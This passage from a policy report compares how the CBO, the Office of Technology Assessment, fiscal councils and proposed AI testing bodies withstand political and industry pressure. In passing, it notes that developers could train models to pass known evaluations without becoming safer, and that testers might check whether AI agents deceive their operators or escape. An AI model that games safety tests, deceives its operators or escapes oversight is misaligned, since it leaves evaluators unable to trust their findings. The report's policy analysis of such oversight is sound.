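Hall was not reappointed when his term ended in 2019. A source told Roll Call (2019) that Mike Enzi, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, had grown unhappy with how well CBO kept him informed. No public evidence links the decision to the health estimates, but a director who hopes for a second term has a reason to keep the committee chairmen happy.

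### The 2025 tax and spending law

Senate Republicans avoided using CBO's usual figures in June 2025. Tax cuts from 2017 were due to expire at the end of that year, and Republicans wanted to make them permanent through the procedure that needs only a simple majority. A bill passed that way may not add to deficits after the period it covers, which in this case ended in 2034. CBO's baseline follows current law, so CBO counted the extension as costing trillions of dollars.

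Budget Committee chairman Lindsey Graham switched to a "current policy" baseline, which assumed the tax cuts would continue anyway. The table shows the effect on the tax part of the bill, using figures from The Hill's *Democrats fail to overturn ruling*.

| Baseline | Added to deficits, 2025–34 | Added after 2034 | Could pass by simple majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | About $3.5 trillion | Yes | No, without major changes |
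| Current policy | No more than $1.5 trillion | No | Yes |

The presiding senator ruled that the Senate had to rely on the Budget Committee's figures, and senators upheld the ruling along party lines. According to the Congressional Record (2025), he answered "No" when asked whether the Senate had ever used a different baseline to enforce its rules on such a bill. Graham replied that earlier chairmen had changed baselines for other purposes, including a farm bill in 2008, and that senators had already voted to give him this authority. He also complained that CBO's revenue estimates for tax cuts were always wrong.

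CBO published two estimates of the bill, each measured against a different baseline. After Trump signed the bill, CBO's final estimate against current law showed it adding $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tax Law to Add $3.4 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025). Against the other baseline, CBO found that the law would reduce deficits, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025).

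CBO remained candid, but the episode showed that a Senate majority can get around CBO by replacing the assumption behind an unwelcome estimate, without changing the office itself. Republicans still relied on CBO. They used its calculations on the new baseline and kept its usual baseline for the other nine parts of the bill.

The White House accused CBO of bias towards Democrats, although its director, Phillip Swagel, had worked in George W. Bush's Treasury. In November 2025 the House Budget Committee questioned him at a hearing about the agency. Eight Republicans sent further questions, which CBO answered publicly in *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026). On 15 January 2026 Cory Mills, a Republican, introduced a one-sentence resolution, *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Another bill introduced that day would have renamed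 the office the "China Budget Office", according to an index to the Congressional Record. BillTrack50 lists no action on the removal resolution after its referral to the Budget Committee.

Congress meanwhile raised CBO's budget from about $70 million in fiscal 2025 to about $75 million in 2026, judging by figures in Swagel's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations* and the previous year's request. Much of the increase went to security after someone gained access to some of the agency's emails. CBO therefore expected to shrink from 274 employees in March 2026 to about 268, and asked for $76.3 million for 2027 so that it could grow to 285.

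Swagel also reported a problem that more money would not solve. CBO used to get data on student borrowers' incomes from the Education Department. In 2024 the department began taking this information from tax records, which CBO has no legal authority to see for that purpose. Although the 1974 act gives the office a broad right to government data, a separate tax law can still block access, even if no one intended that.

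Swagel's second term ends on 3 January 2027, according to the University of Maryland School of Public Policy's *Swagel Reappointed as Director of Congressional Budget Office*. ExecutiveGov's *Congress Extends Phillip Swagel’s Term as Budget Office Director* reported that a Democratic president pro tempore and a Republican Speaker agreed on that term. If today's leaders do not name a successor first, Democrats in both chambers will choose one, and Swagel can stay until they do.

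### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress treated another of its expert offices, the Office of Technology Assessment, very differently. It created the office by statute in 1972 to explain the likely effects of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on the office's board and chose its director. Over 23 years the office produced about 750 studies on subjects such as nuclear war, acid rain and genetic testing.

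The Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 had promised to shrink government and wanted to start with their own branch. Critics of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment complained that its studies arrived too late to affect legislation and duplicated work by GAO, universities and the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Some Republicans also thought the office favoured the Democrats, partly because it had cast doubt on Reagan's plans for missile defence.

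Defenders replied that Congress had no other staff who could explain complex technology without an interest in the outcome. They said the studies saved more than they cost, and credited one on computer purchases at the Social Security Administration with saving $368 million. Amo Houghton, a Republican and former head of the glassmaker Corning, persuaded the House to keep the office on a smaller budget. The Senate refused, and the office closed in September 1995, although the act that created it remains in force.

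Several attempts to revive the office have failed. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to restart it, but the final spending law left the money out. A review that Congress had commissioned recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead. That year GAO set up a science and technology team, which now does much of the same kind of work as the old office. The team would answer to Ueland if the Senate confirmed him, whereas the old one answered to a board on which neither party had a majority.

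### Why one office survived

The obvious explanation is that Congress needed CBO's estimates, but not technology studies, to pass laws. The two offices were similar enough in 1995 for the comparison to be useful.

| In 1995 | CBO | Office of Technology Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $23 million | About $22 million |
| Permanent staff | More than 200 | 143 |
| Main product | Cost estimates for bills | Long studies of technology |
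| Usual time to finish | Days or weeks | Often 18 months or more |
| Who chose the director | Leaders of the two chambers | A board split equally between parties |
| Effect on a bill if no report came | Possible objection on the floor | None |

Cost cannot explain the difference, since closing either office would have saved about the same. Perceived party bias doesn't explain it well either, because many Republicans also distrusted CBO after 40 years of Democratic control of the House. Yet in November 1995, less than two months after the technology office closed, Republicans made President Clinton accept CBO's figures as the test of a balanced budget. In March of that year, the same Congress had also expanded CBO's duties by passing the law that lets senators object to a bill without CBO's estimate of its costs for states and companies.

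Timeliness is a more serious rival explanation. A two-year study will often miss the debate it was meant to inform, and a faster technology office might have had more supporters. However, speed and dependence are hard to separate. CBO works quickly partly because a bill may be waiting for its estimate, which gives committees a reason to fund enough staff. They had less reason to do so for the technology office, because no bill was waiting for a study like the one on acid rain.

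Control over the director may also have mattered. In 1995 the new majority could choose CBO's director, the economist June O'Neill, but it had to share the technology office's board with Democrats. The balanced board was supposed to make both parties trust the office, but it may have left the majority feeling that the office was not theirs to protect. If so, a rule that keeps a testing body independent of the majority could also make the majority more willing to close it.

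The Congressional Research Service is the best evidence that an office can survive even if Congress isn't required to use its work. No bill needs its reports, yet it also survived the 1995 cuts that closed the Office of Technology Assessment. It answers questions from every member's office, often within days, while the technology office worked mainly for committee leaders. Having hundreds of regular users in both parties seems to protect an office.

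Comparing two offices under one hostile Congress can't prove which factor decided the outcome. Congress's dependence on CBO's work is still the most convincing explanation for the office's survival, because it also fits the events of 2017 and 2025, when angry majorities worked around particular CBO numbers but kept the office.

### What could depend on an AI test

Government procurement is the easiest place to create similar demand. Congress could bar agencies from buying a leading AI model unless the American testing centre had published a recent evaluation of it. The centre already supports evaluations for the General Services Administration, but agencies can buy models without them. If the rule were binding, a pause in publication would delay purchases, so departments and AI companies would both press the White House to let publication resume.

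They would also press the centre to hurry. If it could test 20 models a year and agencies wanted 30, the backlog would grow by ten every year. Agencies would start asking for waivers, or for a shorter test that finds less. Congress could allow waivers but make the agency head sign and publish each one, so that the decision to buy an untested model would at least be public.

Licensing would create the strongest dependence, because no company could release a powerful model without a test. Developers would then want a well-funded testing body for the same reason drug companies want a well-staffed FDA. But a failed test could cost a developer billions of dollars, and the body would face lawsuits, lobbying and deadline pressure like that which probably led to some rushed drug reviews. Licensing would also make the testing body a regulator, or a regulator's main source of evidence, so it could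 lose companies' voluntary cooperation.

Requiring a report from the centre before a vote would bring it closest to CBO's own position. The Senate could adopt a rule against considering certain AI bills, such as those that override state AI laws or shield developers from lawsuits, until the centre had reported on the risks of current models. A majority could waive the rule, but would have to do so openly. Such votes are rare, however, and reporting before two or three of them would give few legislators a regular reason to value the centre. CBO, by contrast, writes about a thousand estimates a year and helps members of both parties with their bills.

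All three rules would give people a reason to change how the centre measures risk, just as the Senate changed the baseline in 2025. Suppose 10% of volunteers can complete a dangerous laboratory task without AI, 18% can do it with last year's models, and 22% can with a new one. The new model adds 12 percentage points compared with no AI, but only four compared with last year's models. If a rule barred the government from buying models that add more than ten points, it could buy this one only if the centre used the second comparison.

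Both comparisons are reasonable. The larger number measures how much AI has changed the danger, and the smaller one measures how much blocking this model would help. But if evaluators always used last year's models as the baseline, a series of four-point increases could make the task easy for almost anyone without any model breaking the rule. The centre should publish both figures, as CBO did with its two estimates, and Congress should specify in law which one the rule uses.

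Companies would also learn how to pass the centre's tests. They could train a model to do well on known tests without making it safer, much as lawmakers set tax cuts to expire partly to keep a bill's official cost down. To limit this, the centre would have to keep some tasks secret and replace them often, so it could not be as open about its methods as CBO is.

Two of CBO's practices would transfer better to AI testing. CBO gives confidential advice while a proposal is private but publishes its estimate once the proposal is public. A testing body could tell a developer about a flaw before release and report it publicly afterwards. CBO also publishes an analytic report even if the requester withdraws the request when the work is nearly finished. The same rule would stop a developer from hiding a bad result by withdrawing its model in the last week of testing.

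## What studies of agency survival and independence find

The Congressional Budget Office outlived the Office of Technology Assessment, but one pair of offices can't show how much a protection usually helps. To find more general answers, political scientists have followed hundreds of public bodies over several decades. Some study which bodies governments close, and others study whether independence in law leads to independence in practice. AI testing bodies are too new to appear in this research, so its results apply to them only by analogy.

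### American agencies from 1946 to 1997

In 1976 the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman published *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* He compared the units inside executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 units, about 15%, had disappeared, and he concluded that government organisations rarely die.

Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they were because it missed any that opened and closed between his two lists, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1950. David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by using the government's official manual, which lists closed agencies as well as current ones. Of the 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 (59%) had ended by the close of 1997, although the paper gives the percentage as 62%.

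Lewis then estimated what raises or lowers an agency's *hazard rate*, the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Agencies created by statute had about half the hazard rate of those created by executive action. The rate was about 67% higher when the sitting president and the founding president belonged to different parties. It was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress, because an agency's defenders then had less power to block a closure.

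These effects multiply. Suppose an agency created by executive action has a 50% chance of lasting ten years under presidents of its founder's party. With the other party in the White House throughout, its chance would fall to about 31%. An agency created by statute would have about a 71% chance under the founder's party and 56% under the other. By the same estimates, the American AI testing centre's risk roughly tripled in January 2025, when a Republican president replaced the Democrat who had founded it and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. The centre survived, which is compatible with these estimates because even a tripled risk can be fairly low in any one year.

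Lewis (2004) compared specific protections in a second study of almost the same agencies, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*. He estimated how long an agency with each protection would last if its other features were average.

| Protection | Share of agencies with it | Estimated chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | 42% | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than for executive creations |
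| Exemption from ordinary White House budget review | 9% | Nearly 60%, compared with 20% |
| Party-balance rule for appointments | 5% | More than twice as high |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 14% | 35%, compared with 25% |

The fixed-term result is the weakest of the four and could well be due to chance. Other things equal, an agency with a single head was about three times as likely to last 50 years as one run by a board or commission. Boards did better than ordinary agencies only when they also had fixed terms and a party-balance rule.

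The budget result seems to support rules like the one that lets the National Transportation Safety Board send its budget request straight to Congress. But the exempt group is very mixed, including government corporations such as Amtrak and offices that belong to Congress, and only seven of the agencies had the exemption in their own statutes. Lewis also could not tell when each agency gained the exemption. The safety board got its right about eight years after it opened. An agency that closed in its third year never had the chance to gain such a right, which makes the right look more protective than it is.

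Lewis argues that these protections work partly by keeping an agency's policies close to what the middle of Congress wants, so that Congress has little reason to close it. He had no measure of the agencies' policies, so he assumed this link instead of testing it. If he is right, a testing body with these protections would be safe from the president as long as it didn't upset Congress, but it would not be entirely free to report whatever it found.

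Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that agencies also last because closing one is hard to reverse and building a replacement is expensive, so politicians have reason to wait for good evidence that it has failed. This reasoning suits large agencies better than small technical teams. A minister may think it cheap to close a team of 40 evaluators, and may not realise how long it would take to hire another.

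### British public bodies from 1985 to 2008

The American results might not hold in Britain, where acts are easier to repeal. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 British arm's-length bodies and recorded 420 endings. They classified each body by its main purpose: regulating, making decisions that had to look fair, providing expertise, or representing groups such as consumers. They first did this separately and agreed on 76% of the bodies, so the categories are somewhat unclear.

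Regulators had about half the hazard rate of representative bodies. The researchers think this is because closing a regulator alarms the investors who rely on its rules. Expert bodies, the closest category to an AI testing institute, had a rate about 24% lower than representative bodies, but the margin of error runs from 43% lower to no difference. Legal form mattered more. Non-ministerial departments and executive non-departmental public bodies, which usually have their own staff and budgets, had a rate 46% lower than advisory committees.

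Most surprisingly, Greasley and Hanretty found that a body's risk of closure did not depend on how far the current government's position was from that of the government that had created it. They judged these positions from budget speeches. One explanation they suggest is that parties may avoid closing each other's creations for fear of retaliation. Another, less comforting one is that bodies may adapt to each new government well enough that ministers don't need to close them.

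A body can lose part of its work and still count as a survivor in a study of closures. The Food Standards Agency is one example. Press reports after the 2010 election suggested that the new government might abolish it. The government kept the agency but took away its responsibility for food labelling, where it had argued against retailers' interests. The National Audit Office later linked those changes to the scandal over horse meat in ready meals sold as beef.

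*Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* gives a less optimistic account of parliamentary systems. It uses the histories of all Swedish executive agencies between 1960 and 2014 to argue that governments often reorganise agencies to undo the protections that earlier governments gave them. The British study may have missed some of this because it left out executive agencies.

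### Independence in law and in practice

Researchers measure *legal independence* by reading a body's founding laws and scoring the answers to a list of questions, such as how long the head's term is, whether ministers can dismiss the head for any reason, and who approves the budget. In *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, Gilardi (2005) used an index of this kind to compare regulators in 17 countries. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop later used data on 175 regulators to estimate how much weight each answer should carry.

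*Practical independence* is harder to observe, because ministers rarely put threats in writing. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) estimated it from the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 Western European regulators. For each regulator, they combined the share of changes of government that were followed by a new chief executive within six months and the turnover rate, which is one divided by the average number of years a chief executive stays (0.2 for an average of five years). They counted low scores on both as independence.

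Regulators with stronger legal protection were modestly more independent in practice. A typical increase in legal independence (one standard deviation) improved the practical independence score by about 0.2, on a scale where regulators typically differ by 0.8. A one standard deviation increase in the rule of law, about the gap between Spain and Britain, improved it by about 0.5. Regulators were also more independent where more parties or institutions had to agree before a government could act.

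The result depends on these adjustments. The correlation between legal and practical independence was only 0.03 before Hanretty and Koop adjusted for differences between countries. The result also weakened when they counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six. The raw correlation may be low because countries where politicians interfere more also write stricter laws to reassure investors, which would hide some of the laws' benefit.

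Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence, because a chief executive who always obeys ministers may keep the job for decades. Hanretty and Koop checked the longest-serving heads of the regulators with any sign of political turnover and found no evidence of subservience. Subservience would be harder to rule out at a testing body, where it might simply mean not publishing.

The measure also needs a long record to establish a pattern. The American AI centre would score 100% on political turnover because its director left within weeks of a change of president, but it has been through only one such change.

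The legal index also has gaps. It gives almost no weight to who funds a regulator or controls its budget, because those answers were only weakly related to how independent the rest of the regulator's legal design was. It leaves out how the head is appointed for a similar reason, so the parliamentary veto over appointments at Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility would earn no points. It also doesn't cover whether the body may publish its findings.

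The distinction between the two kinds of independence comes from economists' research on whether central bank independence lowers inflation. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors predicted inflation better. Later studies of whether independence improves results have been inconclusive, according to Hanretty and Koop.

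### Independent fiscal institutions

Fiscal councils, which check governments' budget plans, are a closer match for AI testing bodies because most can only publish their analysis. Xavier Debrun and Tidiane Kinda, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found in 2014 that well-designed councils were associated with stronger public finances and more accurate forecasts, but that simply having a council made little difference. The useful features included independence from politics, a visible role in public debate and a formal role in checking whether governments keep to their own budget rules. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has also scored such bodies on their leadership, legal and financial position, day-to-day operations and openness.

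It is hard to tell whether the councils cause these results. Kopits (2011), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions*, points out that a government may create a council because it already intends to control its borrowing, and would have done so anyway. A council may also have effects that nobody can see, if ministers drop a dubious forecast because they expect criticism. Both problems apply to AI testing bodies. A government that gives its testing body a strong statute might have listened to it without one, and a developer may fix a model because it knows a test is coming.

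Kopits lists eight national bodies that met his definition of an independent fiscal institution. After criticism from three of them, governments cut their budgets or threatened to. Of those three, the Canadian and Swedish bodies survived. Canada's government was also slow to hand over data. President Hugo Chávez had already closed a ninth body, in Venezuela, in 2000 after three years of work. These are too few cases for statistics, but they suggest that when governments act against a body whose main product is criticism, they usually do it through its budget.

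### Hungary's Fiscal Council

The third body on Kopits's list that came under financial pressure was Hungary's Fiscal Council, which he chaired. Hungary's parliament created it in November 2008, during a financial crisis in which the country needed loans from the IMF and the European Union. Parliament elected the council's first members unanimously. The three members had non-renewable nine-year terms, longer than two parliamentary terms, and parliament could remove them only for cause. The council had its own economists and a legal right to government data.

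On paper, this design was stronger than that of most AI testing bodies. The council used it to criticise governments of both main parties. When the Socialist government tried to stop reporting the profits and losses of state-owned companies, the council objected and the government backed down. The next government, led by Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, revived the change and passed it.

Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in spring 2010, enough to amend the constitution. In November, Hungary's Fiscal Council said the draft 2011 budget did not show clearly how the government had reached its main figures, according to MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010). The council also considered the government's forecasts for later years far too optimistic. A Fidesz member of parliament then proposed cutting nearly all of the council's funding. WordDisk's *Fiscal council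 of Hungary*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, puts the cut at about 99%, from 835 million forints to 10 million.

Parliament also abolished the council's staff, replaced its members less than two years into their nine-year terms, and limited its work to a general opinion on the budget. The government said it was saving money. Kopits is hardly neutral, since he lost his post, but the British economist Simon Wren-Lewis also wrote in *Uncertain times in Hungary* (Mainly Macro, 2012) that the government had "effectively abolished" the council.

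The new council had an unpaid, part-time chair, and its other two members were the governor of the central bank and the president of the State Audit Office. Domokos, the audit office's president, wrote that the council's mandate had become stronger. In one respect it had. The Orange Files' *The Budget Council* reports that Hungary's new constitution requires the council's "prior consent" to the budget, whereas the old council could only criticise. But the new council no longer had a team of forecasters. In a 2013 opinion, the Fiscal Council of Hungary relied on outside experts, its own secretariat, and analyses by the audit office and the central bank, which two of its three members ran. A government could weaken an AI testing body in the same way by taking away its evaluators, even while giving it more legal power.

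The Orbán government had less success against the central bank. Kopits writes that it failed to force out the governor because the European Central Bank objected that this would break the Maastricht Treaty. The government could rewrite any Hungarian law, but it could not change an EU treaty alone. He thinks only similar EU rules could have saved the council. Bad press abroad and a bad reaction in the financial markets did not save it, which weakens the hope that investors will protect a fiscal watchdog.

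### How far the results apply to AI testing bodies

Neither large study of agency closures would have included the two oldest AI testing bodies. Greasley and Hanretty left out units inside departments, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Lewis left out research institutions and any office too small for the government manual, which probably rules out the American centre. The agencies they studied were mostly larger, with more staff, clients and legislators to defend them. A small testing body may therefore be easier to close than the estimates suggest, although closing it would save less money and it attracts less hostility.

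Studies also differ on what counts as the end of an agency. Lewis ignores simple name changes, while Greasley and Hanretty treat renaming as a possible ending because a body's reputation is attached to its name. The American centre has had three names since 2023, so it could count as having ended twice under Greasley and Hanretty's standard but not at all under Lewis's. Under both standards, a body that keeps its name but loses most of its staff, as Hungary's council did, counts as surviving.

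Governments also choose which bodies to protect. If they give statutes mainly to bodies that both parties already value, those bodies would have lasted longer anyway, and the studies overstate the effect of a statute. Lewis accounted for the type of work an agency did and whether one party controlled the government when the agency began, but he had no direct measure of the agency's public support. The studies may sometimes understate the effect instead, because legislators also protect bodies they expect a future president to attack.

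The data are also old. Lewis's records end in 1997 and Greasley and Hanretty's in 2008, so neither study covers the American closures and cuts of 2025. For most of Lewis's period, presidents who wanted to end a statutory agency went to Congress. The dismantling of USAID suggests they may not always do so, and if later presidents do the same, a statute will protect an agency less than it used to. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* has also weakened two other protections in Lewis's data, party-balance rules and fixed terms.

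The advantage of a statute probably carries over to AI testing bodies, at least in the United States, because the estimated effect is large and easy to explain. The estimate that a statute halves the risk should not be taken literally for a small technical team. A change of party also seems to endanger agencies in the United States, but the British evidence gives little reason to expect the same in Britain. The case for fixed terms is weak on this evidence alone. Hanretty and Koop's results support writing independence into law, but give reason to expect only a modest change in ministers' behaviour.

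None of these studies measures how candid these bodies are. Researchers would need to compare what a body's staff found with what it published, and find out who asked for any changes. For AI testing, most of those records are held inside governments and companies. Public notices of withheld reports would be the nearest substitute.

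## Proposed designs for AI testing bodies compared under the same pressures

The record of older agencies is only a rough guide to protecting a small AI testing body. This section therefore also compares the designs that governments and researchers have proposed, by working out what would happen to each if politicians or companies turned against it. Most proposals are for a unit inside a department, a statutory unit inside a technical agency, a separate statutory body, or a body outside government that a public authority oversees.

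### Proposals that keep testing inside government

Britain's AI Security Institute is the leading example of a unit inside a department. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified doing this work inside government by arguing that only governments can test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

The American discussion draft *The Great American AI Act* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, would move the testing centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer. The centre could charge fees to the auditors it licenses and to AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and could spend the money without waiting for Congress. It would have to publish summaries of the auditors' findings, but only in aggregate and with any redactions the director thought necessary.

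Obernolte's narrower bill would keep the centre inside NIST at first. It allows but does not require the commerce secretary to study a move. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes the present centre's funding as precarious and its powers as too weak for an emergency, and proposes a much larger version, "CAISI+". CAISI+ would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus up to $275 million to set up. It would have its own line in a multi-year appropriation, and Congress's auditors would review it after three years. Its director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing. The plan includes annual reports to Congress but no duty to publish test results. A summary with the same title by IAPS, the think tank that co-published the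 paper, adds minimum funding levels and an exemption from freedom of information law for sensitive commercial material.

### Proposals for bodies outside ministers' direct control

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommends turning the British institute into a separate statutory body with "operational freedom and limited political control". The new body could share findings with regulators and the public while protecting trade secrets, and companies might pay part of the cost of testing. The paper cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government promised to make independent but never did, and says this made the centre less effective. It suggests modelling the new body on the National Data Guardian, a statutory adviser on health data who issues guidance but has no regulatory powers.

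The Tony Blair Institute opposes making the testing body a regulator, because companies might stop trusting it. Others think trust has not achieved enough. The campaign group ControlAI wants to make the testing body an independent regulator under its department. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a statutory power to access models among the gaps in British law (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

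In the United States, several proposals would put the testers outside government. Under the FAS plan for a National AI Laboratory, the Commerce Department would pay a contractor to run it, mainly because of salaries. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times as much. The freedom to publish should also attract researchers tired of commercial secrecy, according to the plan. A prototype might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

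Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes a market of licensed private organisations, rather than one laboratory, to check AI systems against government standards. Companies would choose whether to take part. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would add a federal clearinghouse to accredit the auditors and assign them to companies, with fees from companies that opt in. In it, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that *Trump v. Slaughter* and other rulings have made government agencies less able to provide neutral oversight. These plans are at an early stage. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that much of the necessary structure does not yet exist, even as companies rush to sign agreements with evaluators they have chosen.

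### Four designs and five events

This comparison assumes that the department unit resembles Britain's institute today and that the agency unit follows Obernolte's narrower bill. It also assumes that the separate body has a duty to publish and the same protection from dismissal as the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), but cannot compel access to models, and that the laboratory works under a government contract, as the FAS plan proposes.

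The ratings below are this report's own analysis, not findings from the proposals. "Strong" means someone could probably prevent the harm or force the government to change the law before doing it. "Some" means someone could delay or reduce the harm, and "weak" means opponents could do little except object.

| Event | Unit in a department | Statutory unit in a technical agency | Separate statutory body | Laboratory under contract |
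|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new government changes the mission | Weak: the minister decides | Some: the listed duties remain | Strong: the minister needs a new act | Weak: the department changes the tasks |
| The budget falls by 30% | Some: the department can help | Some: the agency can help | Weak: there is no host to help | Some: the contractor can find staff other work |
| The head is dismissed | Weak: the department can move anyone | Weak: the secretary can choose another director | Strong in Britain, weak in the US | Some: the contractor is the employer |
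| A minister blocks a report | Weak: the minister controls release | Weak: publication is optional | Strong: publication is a legal duty | Weak: the contract may require approval |
| A leading company withdraws its models | Some: ministers can press the company | Some: the department can press the company | Weak: the body can only publicise the refusal | Weak: the laboratory can only publicise the refusal |

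The separate body does best when the threat is to candour and worst when it is to testing capacity.

### A new mission or a smaller budget

A minister can change the mission of a unit within their department by announcement, as Peter Kyle did when he renamed the British institute. Ten days later, he explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025).

If the testing body were a unit within an agency, the secretary could not cancel its duty to evaluate American models, but a compliant director could interpret that duty narrowly and assign most of the staff to Chinese models. Members of Congress could object at hearings and put conditions in the next spending bill. If it were a separate body, the minister would have to ask Parliament to change the act.

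The contract laboratory's distance from government gives it only limited protection. Experts cited by FAS say the best sponsors decide what a laboratory should study and let it decide how. A new government could therefore change the laboratory's mission by giving it a new list of tasks. The contractor could refuse, but it would risk losing the contract. A market of private auditors has a similar weakness, because a government could change what every auditor looks for by rewriting the standards.

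Under any of the designs, long computing contracts would make a budget cut fall mainly on staff. If a third of the budget were committed to computing, a 30% cut to the total would reduce everything else by 45%.

A friendly minister or agency head could make up part of the loss from another programme. A separate body could complain publicly to Parliament, but it would have no larger budget to draw on. A contractor with other clients could keep evaluators employed, but on other work. Fees would help any of the four designs. If companies paid half the budget, a 30% cut to the public half would reduce the total by 15%. If the fee were optional, however, companies could also withdraw their half.

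### A dismissed director or a blocked report

A department could transfer the head of its own unit, and the commerce secretary could replace the director of the agency unit. In Britain, dismissing the head of the separate body would require a parliamentary committee's consent, but an American version of the body would probably lose this protection under *Slaughter*.

The contract laboratory's director works for the contractor, so an angry minister would have to persuade the contractor to act against the director. This gives the director some protection, but the contractor would also want its contract renewed. A body outside government is less protected if a public authority chooses its leaders. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that inspects the auditors of American public companies. In July 2025 the commission's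 new chairman asked the board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she left within days.

Suppose instead that the director stays and a minister objects to a finished report. In a department unit, the minister tells the press office not to release it. The director can argue or resign, and staff can leak it at the risk of their careers. The agency unit's director could lawfully publish the report but might then lose the job. The director could also send the findings to the National Security Council, but its members work for the president, who may want the report withheld.

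The separate body would publish the report, and the minister could only try to persuade it to wait, unless the act included a national security power to block publication. At the contract laboratory, publication would depend on the contract, and government sponsors often insist on reviewing papers before release. Repeated blocking would drive away researchers who had come for the freedom to publish, but too slowly to get a particular report released.

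Private auditors would be more independent of ministers than of the companies they audit. The Great American AI Act draft has the same rule on company consent as Obernolte's narrower bill, and it would bar any government from using information a company had shared to regulate that company.

### A company that stops cooperating

None of the four designs stops a leading company from withdrawing its unreleased models, because none includes a legal power to demand access. The designs differ mainly in who could put pressure on the company.

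Ministers can telephone an AI company's chief executive, reconsider government contracts or threaten legislation. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing last summer but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The American Commerce Department has even more leverage because it can restrict exports, as it did with Anthropic's Fable. But ministers who want a company's next investment may not use their leverage. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns more broadly that the close relations a testing body needs with companies to get access can reduce the appetite for tougher enforcement.

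A regulator could order a company to cooperate, but the strongest models are mostly on American servers, and a company might respond to a British order by delaying its British launch. An opt-in system relies on rewards instead. Fathom expects companies to take part because passing would earn them public trust and clearer legal obligations, which they would lose by leaving. A company that could choose its own auditor might replace a strict one with a lenient one, so the proposed clearinghouse would assign the auditors.

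More computing equipment could also help. CAISI+ would have a highly secure facility where evaluators could run a developer's model themselves, probably on a few hundred advanced chips, so the company could not end a test by switching off their connection. But the company would first have to agree to hand over the model, its most valuable asset, and many companies would refuse.

### How the protections interact

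A testing body that is separate from ministers may also lose access to secret information. The American centre coordinates a taskforce on national security testing that had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. A body outside government would have to negotiate for similar help. The obstacle is more trust than law, since contractors whose staff hold security clearances already run American nuclear weapons laboratories.

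Governments could split testing between national security experts and outside testers. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who suggested that national security experts might be needed to test whether AI can help people make biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers might check whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape. This may be efficient, but it would leave some of the most alarming findings with the testers whom ministers can most easily silence. Independent reviewers with security clearances could reduce the risk of suppression by reading the classified results and reporting to legislators.

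A testing body funded by a levy but without the right to publish could be fully staffed and still release none of its findings. The levy might even make findings easier to suppress, because legislators could no longer threaten to withhold money until reports appeared. A body with a duty to publish but no secure funding can report freely until a government cuts its budget in response.

The proposal to make the CAISI+ director a presidential adviser also conflicts with protecting the director from dismissal. Presidents are unlikely to listen to an adviser they distrust and cannot replace. Congress could avoid the conflict by giving the advisory role to one person and the final decision on reports to another.

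A testing body that is independent of ministers can still have close ties to companies. The British research funder ARIA is a separate statutory body, yet its chair, Matt Clifford, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) called this "a clear conflict of interest". A testing body would need strict rules on outside jobs as well as protection from ministers. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* goes further and argues that safety evaluation must be insulated from industry partnerships. That would be difficult for any body that borrows unreleased models from companies.

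### The case for staying close to ministers

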